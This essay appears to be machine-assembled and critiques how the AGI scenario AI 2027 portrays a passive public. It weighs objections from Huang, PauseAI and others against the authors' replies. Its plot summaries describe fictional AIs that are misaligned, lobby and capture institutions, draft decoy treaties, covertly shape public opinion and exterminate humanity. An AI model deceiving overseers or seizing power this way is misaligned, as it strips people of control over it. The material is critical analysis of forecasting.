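# Critiques of the passive public in AGI scenario forecasting

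## AGI scenarios and the part the public plays in AI 2027

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future, offered as a prediction or a plan. Writers on artificial intelligence use these forecasts to describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, might arrive and what would follow. An ordinary forecast attaches a probability to a date, but a scenario writer also has to decide what companies, governments and the public would do next.

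The debate over how AGI scenarios treat the public has centred mainly on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes an American public that dislikes AI, fears for its jobs and decides very little while a single company builds machines cleverer than anyone alive. Critics think this underrates mass politics, courts, unions and people outside the United States. The authors reply that events would move too fast and too secretly for the public to act in time. Both positions depend on details that are easy to misremember, because the public appears often in the scenario but seldom for more than a sentence or two.

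### Authors and method

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted AI that reasons in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style.

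Five people wrote AI 2027. They started with the period up to mid-2025, asked themselves what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of governments, companies or other parties, and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. They finished the "race" ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful route from roughly the same starting point. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

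AI 2027 has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI take-off, AI goals and security. None deals with public opinion or domestic politics, so the approval ratings and crowd sizes, unlike the figures for chips or coding speed, have no published model behind them. They rest only on the authors' judgement and the results of the exercises.

A modal scenario is the single storyline its authors consider most likely, though it can still be improbable. A median forecast is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. To prevent misunderstandings, the authors added a note to the web version of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers, for instance, was 2030. The same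 caution applies to the politics, since a protest that fails in the most likely scenario might succeed in many others.

Inference Magazine's reviewer recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI companies' own circles. The reviewer also quotes one of its authors, who describes the scenario as a conservative one in which trends hold and "nobody does an insane thing". That description leaves open whether a mass movement that halted the leading company would have counted as insane.

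### The plot and its dates

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing whichever American firm is ahead, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By early 2026, OpenBrain's models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. Specialists use the term internal deployment when a company uses a model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever doing so. About 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, along with the Chinese spies who help steal it in February. Everyone else judges AI by older products, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that lag in public understanding to grow.

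In March 2027, Agent-3 takes over coding. Agent-4 follows in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and its 300,000 copies together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. This is an intelligence explosion, a rapid speed-up in AI progress once AI does most AI research. In the race ending, it leads by December to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

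Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its training has given it goals other than the ones OpenBrain wrote down. The company's safety team finds warning signs, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using the model. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, and its successors exterminate humanity in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee returns to models whose reasoning people can read and regains control. The world becomes rich and peaceful under American leadership, and the committee controls the AIs.

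The public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027, and *AI 2027* names December as probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future. That leaves the public under three months to find out, object and win. *AI 2027* allows that the advances of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. If the whole sequence ran five times slower, the same window would last a year or so, giving people much more time to organise.

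### The public before the vote

Ordinary people first appear in AI 2027 as customers. In 2025 most of them will not let an AI agent buy things unsupervised, but over the next few years they get used to letting small purchases go through. In late 2026 the stock market is up 30% for the year, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people demonstrate against AI in Washington. AI 2027 gives the protest half a sentence, with no organisers or demands, and in the next paragraph the Department of Defense is quietly contracting with OpenBrain. The scenario does not mention that autumn's midterm elections.

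For the first half of 2027, the public has little to react to. OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3, which postpones job losses and, in May, eases some of the pressure on the President's circle. Secrecy therefore hides the danger and also delays the grievance most likely to make people protest. As the company tightens security, it dismisses some staff who sympathise with AI safety, or removes their access, for fear that they might talk.

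OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI, and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. AI then spreads quickly into everyday use by firms, institutions and people. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, which gives it a net approval of −35%. People see AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs. In the same month, OpenBrain's American competitors push for regulation to slow it down, but they fail because the President already supports OpenBrain. Most of the country and the rest of the industry now oppose OpenBrain, but nobody in the story tries to bring them together.

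By August OpenBrain's net approval rating is sliding towards −40%, and the White House knows how unpopular the technology is. Officials "placate the public" with job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and then focus entirely on beating China. A few lines later, Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same verb for the administration's hawks, who get tighter chip controls, wiretaps on OpenBrain employees and new restrictions on the company's internet connections. The concessions to the hawks change how the race proceeds, while those to the public compensate for its effects.

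In AI 2027, a leak in October leads the *New York Times* to report that a secret OpenBrain AI is out of control, that it can help make biological weapons and that it could automate most white-collar jobs. A "massive backlash" follows, amplified in part by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country.

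That last figure, unlike the approval rating, measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns. A voter can dislike AI for years without ranking it above prices or immigration. AI 2027 describes widespread dislike in July but reports that AI has become salient only in October. Unemployment can hardly explain the jump, since it has risen by just 1% in twelve months and is still within its historic range, although AI now does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. The trigger is the news that the company and the government had been hiding something dangerous.

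The backlash leads the government to expand its contract with OpenBrain and set up the Oversight Committee, a joint management body on which several government employees sit beside the company's leaders. AI 2027 gives three reasons for the move: the misalignment, the concentration of power in one private company, and ordinary concerns such as job loss. It adds that officials were nervous before the memo came out. Only the worry about jobs is plainly the public's own, but public anger deserves part of the credit, because the White House had offered little more than job training in August and acts after the newspaper story and the subpoenas. The White House announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight, but the public has no representative on the committee.

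OpenBrain's employees have more success that month. The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after "intense employee protests". This is the only collective action in the text that people organise themselves and win outright. AI 2027 does not explain why the protests work, which is somewhat puzzling because a walkout would disrupt the company far less than it once would have. By June most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully, and by September the rest can barely follow what the machines are doing. Perhaps the staff still have influence because they hold security clearances and know things a newspaper would print. The executive they keep in place then feigns neutrality before the committee and proposes a compromise that lets research continue at almost full speed.

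### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The debate beforehand is about the strength of the evidence and DeepCent being two months behind, and nobody mentions public opinion.

In November, China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' arguments about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, he nods, and the race continues. The public's preference gets one sentence and has no effect. Inference Magazine's review quotes this passage and calls it extremely unrealistic because great powers fear upsetting the nuclear balance. Its objection doesn't mention that the President ignores a majority. The review's plot summary also omits the American backlash, going straight from the newspaper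 leak to other countries' reactions.

By the holidays, two months after the scandal, the mood is one of "incredible optimism". Output is soaring, politics has become less partisan, and every phone has wonderful new apps. People who warn that Agent-5, the latest model, is gathering power look like cranks, because earlier predictions of AI-made plagues and market crashes did not come true.

This is the least developed part of AI 2027's account of the public. In October legislators call for AI to be stopped and issue subpoenas, but the story never returns to what the subpoenas produced. AI 2027 clearly explains why elite opinion changes. Agent-5 lobbies and gives advice with great skill, and an appendix adds that the plot would hold even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But in December only powerful officials can talk to Agent-5 directly, and it isn't released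 to the public until 2028. AI 2027 attributes the fading of everyone else's anger to growth and better software, but it would need to say more for a reader to believe that the anger faded so quickly.

After that the public is both contented and powerless. In 2028 people lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced, because AIs inside the government handle the transition so well. Displaced workers flock to high-paying factory jobs in special economic zones exempt from the usual rules. This ending does not mention the presidential election of November 2028. By 2029 most people either pretend to work or live on a luxurious basic income. Those who are still afraid can enjoy the entertainment or "post angry screeds into the void". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that most people would not resist even if the AIs turned on them, because the AIs have captured the political institutions. In 2030 the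 robot economy spreads into inhabited land, which they say would have sparked resistance earlier. A few months later the AIs release their biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending

The other ending begins with the clearest case of public influence in the text. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, due to "the immense public pressure as well as their own fears of misalignment". In the first ending it votes 6–4 against slowing down, so two of the ten members account for the difference between the two futures. Until the vote, the public behaves identically in both endings, with the same leak, the same backlash and the same 20%. The endings differ because a handful of insiders respond differently to the same pressure.

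People are still angry after the vote. Some want AI shut down, some want to race harder, some ask the government to rescue them, and some blame it. AI tops Gallup's poll on the country's biggest problem for the first time. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, modelled on its COVID pandemic payments. This is the only law in either ending that AI 2027 connects with the public mood, and once again it compensates people without changing what OpenBrain does.

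The President and the committee continue to make the major decisions. The President folds the trailing American companies into OpenBrain, and the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials. In February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model sets out several strategies towards China, including a deal. After consulting the committee, the President picks the most confrontational, "We win, they lose". Meanwhile, job losses are accelerating, and populists on the left and right demand stricter controls.

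In March 2028, during an election campaign, AI is voters' top concern, and "mostly they want it to stop". OpenBrain's net approval has recovered to about −20%. The Vice President runs on having prevented dangerous superintelligence. Every candidate supports a safety net for people who lose their jobs and promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leadership. They all also promise some blend of safety and victory over China, but none offers to stop AI development. The following month, the committee's project produces a superintelligence.

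The public does constrain the committee during the campaign, without taking any action. The committee controls the best political adviser in history and could use it to pick the next president. Instead, it gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism, partly because a member might blow the whistle, and partly because it expects Congress, the public and the courts to react badly to anything else. This expected reaction has an influence that the 2026 march on Washington did not, but it protects only the fairness of the vote and has no bearing on whether the superintelligence gets built.

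In May the President announces superhuman AI, and the project releases a smaller version to everyone, with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. A footnote adds that nobody tells the public about these instructions. Two months later the United States and China agree a treaty, which AI 2027 attributes to the AIs' case for verification, general unease about the pace, and public opinion in favour of a deal. Americans, who had long felt that others had inflicted AI on them, grow optimistic for the first time in years. It is hard to tell how far these views are still their own, since the assistant on their phones has instructions to improve their feelings about AI. The two superintelligences drafted the treaty as a decoy to cover their own bargain, which the American one reports to the White House.

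In AI 2027, people at town halls in September ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he vaguely refers to a committee of experts. His opponent wants Congress to have control, but he replies that Congress would be much too slow. The public is "mostly mollified", and he wins the November election easily. By 2029 most people have a basic income and an AI adviser that answers honestly except on certain topics. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, and the AI's skill at public relations reduces dissent.

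The largest public mobilisation in AI 2027 takes place in China around 2030. Pro-democracy protests spread surprisingly widely, and the Communist Party cannot suppress them because its own AI systems sabotage its efforts. The protests turn into a bloodless coup supported by drones, and democratic elections follow. The superintelligences on both sides of the Pacific had been planning the coup for years, and the crowds bring down the government only after the AIs have decided that it will not be able to stop them. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries around the world join a federal government that the United States clearly controls.

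Kokotajlo and colleagues take the question of public power more seriously in an appendix on who rules afterwards than anywhere in the main narrative. They argue that the arrangement of 2028 cannot last, because people with access to cheap intelligence would eventually realise how much power the committee holds and demand its return to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give way or end democracy. One way the public could regain control is through a split in the committee. Members who favour democracy alert the press or Congress, the AIs cannot serve only one side, and Congress gains real influence. Power may then spread outwards until it returns fully to the public. The opposite outcome is easier to reach, since a united committee with a superintelligence could probably keep power indefinitely. They consider both futures plausible, but think the contest would most likely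 have been over by 2028, with the outcome known to every member of the committee and not necessarily to anyone else.

### Courts, unions and other institutions in the text

A veto point is a place in a political or legal system where someone can stop or delay a decision. The United States has many, and AI 2027 deals with most of them in a single footnote. Its February 2027 section calls the executive branch basically the only actor that can stop OpenBrain. According to the footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. The footnote also lists pre-empting state legislation among the favours a friendly White House can do for the company. This is the scenario's only mention of American states as lawmakers, and it presents them as an obstacle for Washington to remove.

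AI 2027 implies that lawsuits could seriously obstruct the central political move in its slowdown ending. In August 2027 of the scenario, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. AI 2027 notes that this would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the rival chief executives resisted. When the President carries out the plan in the slowdown ending, another note explains that it is possible only because those executives cooperate. They file no lawsuits, accept token payments and get positions in the merged project.

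The two notes do not quite contradict each other. Stopping OpenBrain in February would require a plaintiff who knew what Agent-2 could do, and hardly anyone does, whereas a company that is about to lose its data centres knows it and can afford lawyers. But after October the secret is out, and still no one sues, whether a state attorney general, a displaced worker or a citizens' group. The only other lawsuit in the text is a real one, Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman of OpenAI. AI 2027 cites it because the court documents revealed an old email about the danger of an AGI dictatorship. The case is a fair example of how slow courts can still force private papers into the open.

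AI 2027 does not mention trade unions anywhere in its narrative, footnotes or appendices, and it uses the word "strike" only in its military sense. There are no referendums, ballot measures or boycotts, and no town or county objects to a data centre, although OpenBrain and its competitors are building the largest in the world. The scenario names civil society once, in 2029, when it raises the question of whether civil society should hold some kind of debate about alternatives. Protests by people worried about their jobs are mentioned again only in a footnote, which lists them with people falling in love with AIs among 2027 news items that would once have sounded like science fiction.

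A story of this length has to leave most things out, so the absence of unions from AI 2027 is not a prediction that they will do nothing. AI 2027 gives reasons for setting aside Congress and the courts, which a critic can dispute, but it gives none for setting aside unions, states and local governments.

### From opinion to decision

Public involvement can mean four different things, and the dispute over the passive public depends on distinguishing them. People can hold an opinion, which polls measure. They can mobilise, by marching, organising, leaking or refusing to work. They can have leverage, meaning that people outside government and company leadership can change what those leaders do. And they can make the decision, through a vote on the question itself or through representatives who have the power to refuse.

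The public in *AI 2027* has opinions throughout, at least until an AI instructed to improve those opinions reaches people's phones. The public sometimes mobilises, but on a modest scale for a country of more than 300 million. Its leverage is small and uneven. It can obtain money and procedural fairness fairly reliably, but it helps to change the course of the technology only once, in one of the two endings. It almost never decides what happens. It comes closest in the 2028 election, but the option most people wanted in March is not available.

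Calling this public passive is therefore only roughly right, and it obscures what is in dispute. Polls showing that people dislike AI don't count against the scenario, because AI 2027 itself puts disapproval at 60%. Large demonstrations would be somewhat stronger evidence against it. The scenario would be seriously weakened by evidence of outsiders changing what an AI company or a government does, early enough to affect the outcome. AI 2027 also can't rely on speed and secrecy alone to explain the public's lack of influence, because in its own slowdown ending public pressure helps sway the committee within weeks of the leak.

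## The objection that forecasts leave out people's power to choose

Saffron Huang thinks that publishing *AI 2027* in the form it took makes the real public more passive, even if the scenario is right about its fictional public. In the story, the public learns about Agent-4 with less than three months left to act, whereas people who read it when it came out in April 2025 had two and a half years.

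Huang studies the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic and co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on AI and democracy. Shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, she posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She developed the argument in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a recorded conversation with the editor Jessica Dai.

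### Huang's case

Huang first objects to how the authors advertise their forecasting records and research, then present their forecast as a continuous story full of dates and percentages. She thinks that people who haven't thought much about AI will conclude that experts have worked out what is coming and that it is basically inevitable. The authors say they hope it won't happen, but they say so in a footnote. She has a similar complaint about their charts. The authors draw a line and explain that the margin of error is very large, but readers still remember the line. If the margins are that wide, she asks, why anchor people on this line and not a completely different one?

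She also looked for places where a reader could step in, and found none marked. She would have liked the authors to name the main drivers of AI progress and explain what someone could do to change their direction. Dai suggests that the text could have named, at each tipping point, the government or company action that would have led to a different outcome. Huang points out that players in the authors' tabletop exercises make choices and see the consequences at once, whereas readers of the finished story see only one path. Both would have preferred something closer to a choose-your-own-adventure book. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a little like this. It sets out five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against several futures.

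Huang also finds the cast too neat: the US, China, the President, OpenBrain's chief executive, and the public as "this one unitary mass". She almost immediately takes back the last part, saying that it isn't true and that she is being a little unfair. She is right to take it back, because *AI 2027* separates OpenBrain's staff from its critics and the opposition party from the administration, and after the slowdown vote its citizens want at least four incompatible things. A milder version of her complaint still holds. None of these groups has a name, a leader or a plan, so a reader can't see how one of them might have done better.

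Huang concedes less on coordination. Climate scientists' projections usually come with something for governments to do together, which is to cut emissions. *AI 2027* describes its slowdown ending, in a closing note, as muddling through by luck, rude awakenings, technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Huang sees very little coordination there, and the plot mostly supports her. The slowdown ending includes a decoy treaty, but people from rival countries never negotiate a limit on AI and make it hold.

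Huang finds it odd that the choice between extinction and a flourishing galaxy depends on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, which leaves "two random people" to settle the fate of the universe. She calls that bleak. But she doesn't mention that public pressure helps to swing the slowdown vote. Outside pressure matters most when a vote is that close, so a campaigner could find the scene encouraging. The authors never point this out, and Huang's complaint is more or less that they overlook this kind of public influence.

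### How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Since at least the 1930s, social scientists have written about predictions that alter their own outcomes, mostly without AI in mind. They often use the word "performativity" for how a description of the world can help bring about what it describes.

Moore's law is a good example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the doubling continued for decades. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the prediction came true partly because people in the industry believed it and invested accordingly. A chip maker that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too, whether or not it wanted that pace. Equipment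 suppliers aimed at the same dates, so the machines were ready when needed. An AI race could work the same way if every company and government reads that the others will not stop. Huang's own example is venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money, which then helps the product win.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, described the opposite case in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would concentrate and that workers would sink further into misery. Socialists spread the prediction, and workers who heard it realised how weak they were when bargaining alone. They organised and bargained together, which slowed or prevented the decline Marx had predicted. The example suits this debate well because a gloomy forecast about ordinary people became one of their reasons for organising.

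If a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, people's reactions may change its actual probability to f(p). The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing mainly about prices, showed that at least one such p exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the announcement. So people's reactions to a public forecast don't necessarily make it wrong.

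Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody hears a forecast, and each percentage point announced frightens people into reducing that chance by half a point. A forecaster who announces 80% brings the real chance down to 40% and looks like an alarmist. A forecaster who allows for the reaction announces about 53%, which matches the real chance once people have responded.

Suppose the event is a pause in AI development, and that believing in it makes it more likely. If people think a pause has a 5% chance, hardly anyone works for it, and 5% is correct. If they think it has a 60% chance, enough politicians and volunteers join in to make 60% correct. Either forecast is accurate once people believe it, so a forecaster can't use accuracy to decide which to publish. Better forecasting skill doesn't resolve Huang's objection, because the forecaster is partly choosing the outcome, whether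 or not they mean to.

How readers react to *AI 2027* determines which of these cases it resembles. Dai raises the 2016 American election, after which some people blamed forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory for keeping her supporters at home. She admits that this is a post hoc story and that nobody will admit to having stayed at home. Experiments provide better evidence. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that people who saw a candidate's probability of winning became more certain of the result than people who saw the expected vote share. In a game where voting cost money, lopsided odds also made participants less likely to vote. Confident forecasts can therefore discourage people from acting, at least when acting requires little sacrifice and the stakes are small, as in these experiments, where no participant thought their life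 was at risk.

None of these scholars was writing about AI scenarios. Huang applies the idea to them directly, though her only evidence about readers is one friend in AI safety who found *AI 2027* depressing. She is concerned with how the stories affect people. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* addresses a different worry with a similar name, some people's fear that an AI trained on stories about murderous AIs will learn to behave like them.

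### The activists' version

The idea that AI cannot be stopped had critics well before *AI 2027*. In December 2022, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without properly considering it. She listed technologies that people had delayed or left alone despite their apparent value, such as human cloning. She also questioned whether AI development was really an arms race, since a country wins nothing by building a machine it can't control. She asked readers to treat the pace of AI as a decision people are making.

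PauseAI, a network of protest groups, has turned this into an argument about organising. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his co-author Matilda da Rui call the belief that nobody can stop AI a powerful self-fulfilling prophecy, because it is a large part of why nobody tries. They criticise fatalism in general, which they find among the public, company leaders and AI safety specialists. Their 2026 piece, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, sets out what they think it takes to overcome this fatalism.

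Da Rui and Fournes start with the MEP Saskia Bricmont, who supported PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public backing. They think she is typical. A legislator can find a briefing about catastrophic risk convincing and still do nothing, because acting would have downsides for her and none of her voters has raised the subject. A better briefing won't change that, but several months of letters from constituents might.

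Somebody has to organise those letters, and conviction alone doesn't produce organisers. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, rather than in the strength of their beliefs. Da Rui and Fournes also borrow the writers Mark and Paul Engler's idea that a shocking event can set off a brief surge of mass participation, but only an existing movement can put that surge to use.

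This fits the plot of *AI 2027* well. *AI 2027* attributes the fading of the October backlash to growth and good apps. An organiser would say it faded because millions of angry people had nothing to join.

That explanation is at least as good as the one in the text, but it raises a difficulty for the forecast. If the backlash fades because nobody had organised, the outcome depended on what people did in 2025 and 2026, when they could have been reading *AI 2027*.

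Kokotajlo and colleagues tend to discuss public unrest as a shock from outside. A writer called Yitzi published an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. They replied that this could happen, but that if a crash, a war and unrest each had, say, a 30% chance, none of them would belong in the most likely storyline, even though at least one would probably occur. The arithmetic is sound, since three independent 30% chances give about a 66% chance of at least one. But readers can join a campaign, whereas they have little influence over a war over Taiwan. If campaigners raised the chance of unrest from 30% to 50%, the chance of at least one of the three events would only rise to about 76%, but unrest would now be as likely as not and could reasonably be included in the main story.

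It is less clear whether forecasts like this one put recruits off. Da Rui and Fournes report that around 200 people a month apply to volunteer, that newcomers arrive faster than the organisation can absorb them, and that its main shortage is money. They were asking for donations at the time, so they had a reason to stress that shortage. Even so, a group whose main problem was discouraged recruits would probably describe itself differently. The figures don't include people who never applied because they thought it hopeless.

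In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's own British branch predicts that AI progress, rather than deliberate effort, will be the main driver of its growth. It models public concern as a bell curve, with people joining once their concern passes a threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, one person in 740 is past it. If AI progress then raises everybody's concern by one standard deviation, one person in 44 is past it, and after another such rise, one in six. A steady increase in concern would therefore produce very fast early growth, even if the organisers got no better at their work.

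The two views can be reconciled, because events may determine how many people become alarmed while earlier organising determines what they can do about it. Surveys suggest that many people are alarmed. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, though Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says that turning this wariness into action is a challenge. European resistance to genetically modified crops is an encouraging precedent for campaigners, but it took a long time to build. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on its lessons for AI protest, dates public and political indifference from 1973 to 1996.

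### The authors' replies

In the Reboot conversation, Huang summarises Kokotajlo's answer to her post. He said that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to influence the outcome that much. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also assumes that there are "no adults in the room", so he would rather have a broad public conversation than get a few powerful people to use their influence.

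*AI 2027* supports him on intentions. Its footnote says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, but that its authors are emphatically not doing this. If anything, they want what happened to Marx's forecast to happen to theirs.

The modest estimate of their influence is harder to accept. A broad public conversation is only worth starting if it might change something, and Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his reach. The team had also worked to extend that reach. Lifland explains in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that they took what they thought would happen and tried to make it engaging.

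The case for describing the default first is stronger. Nobody can judge what a policy would change without some idea of what would happen otherwise, and a doctor gives the diagnosis before the treatment. Huang replies that the group could have waited and published the forecast and recommendations together. Instead, the warning circulated for fifteen months without the full recommendations. These came in July 2026, when the group published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the group's work, considers the missing advice a strong criticism of the scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he compares the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

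AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* urges readers to act with urgency but not certainty. It describes a better-prepared world in which companies disclose what their internal AIs can do and the public engages deeply with the evidence that those AIs are safe. Most of its suggestions are careers in policy, technical research, journalism or information security. It suggests that people with other jobs join the public debate, talk to friends and family, or donate. It mentions organised public advocacy in one sentence, as something that "may also play an important role".

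A PauseAI volunteer commented under the post that the list should include activism. While keeping an unrelated day job, the volunteer had lobbied state and federal officials and held a protest, and a representative's office had confirmed that repeated calls and emails raised its awareness of AI risk. Another reader in the AI Futures Project thread replied that activism over the past 20 years had been at least as likely to make things worse as better. The authors have some grounds for caution. Their post asks readers not to take extreme, uncooperative actions, and a frightened reader may do harm. Stop AI, another protest group, said that one of its senior members had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. According to Transformer, the group denounced him and warned the authorities. Nothing in that account links him to *AI 2027*,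 but the episode suggests that fear can lead to violence as well as passivity.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* replies to calls for more human agency by arguing that writing a proposal out as a scenario exposes "applause lights", or empty appeals to values that nobody opposes. On this view, someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI should try writing down how it would happen. This is a fair challenge to Huang, who says a good deal about leverage points in general and very little about any particular one. It applies equally to AI Futures Project, which could have written out a successful campaign in detail but gave the one it included only half a sentence.

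### What readers did with it

Within a few weeks of publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the forecast's website and 166,000 views of one interview. They spoke to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, interviewed Lifland, evidently because it thought the forecast could help its cause or at least interest its audience.

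Some readers reacted as Huang feared. Her friend was discouraged, and Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, told Kokotajlo that the report had left him with about two hours of dark thoughts about the future. Douthat still spread the argument by inviting Kokotajlo onto his podcast. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes a slower kind of discouragement, in which a frightening date exhausts people and, if it passes quietly, makes the next warning harder to believe. One of the authors replied that he had sincerely thought the timeline was that short.

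Other readers responded to AI 2027 by acting. Yitzi wrote a rival scenario, which the authors say is what they had hoped for, and sceptics offered them bets. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that he has been telling lots of people to read it. He also discusses what would be worth investing in if the world manages to pause AI, so he evidently does not think the ending is fixed. Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* urged people to take the timeline seriously, but this is weaker evidence that the scenario moved people to act, because Larsen, one of its co-authors, founded the organisation. One reader repeatedly pressed the AI Futures Project in its comments section on whether it was talking to grassroots organisers and to both left and right.

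Almost all of these people already followed AI closely, and all of them chose to speak up. A reader who closed the page feeling helpless would leave no record. The visitor count doesn't distinguish between readers who were alarmed, bored or newly active. A fair test would give one group of ordinary readers *AI 2027* as published and another group a version with the points of leverage marked, then record how many in each group wrote to a representative or joined a campaign. So far, only a couple of anecdotes support the claim that *AI 2027* discouraged people from acting. There is more evidence that it moved people to act, but most of it comes from people who needed little persuading.

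Vice President JD Vance is the most powerful known reader of *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 *New York Times* interview, he told Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He treated a pause as a real option, which many officials would not have done at the time. But his stated reason for hesitating is the one that OpenBrain's leaders and the President act on in the scenario's race ending, and he didn't mention what American voters might want.

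## The normal-technology objection that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that hospitals, employers and regulators decide most of the pace of AI, often without meaning to, and that the process takes decades. When Douthat asked Vance about a pause, both men instead treated the pace as something a government could decide. Narayanan, who directs Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, and his colleague Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, eleven days after *AI 2027* came out. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have paired the two ever since.

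Narayanan and Kapoor use the title *AI as Normal Technology* to make three claims. They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people can and should stay in control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Their claim about control brings them close to Huang. In their newsletter of the same name, they write that human, institutional and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

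### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes changes laws, social norms and the structure of firms. AI companies control invention and much of innovation, but adoption and diffusion depend mostly on other people. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the speed of these last two stages depends on how fast human behaviour can change.

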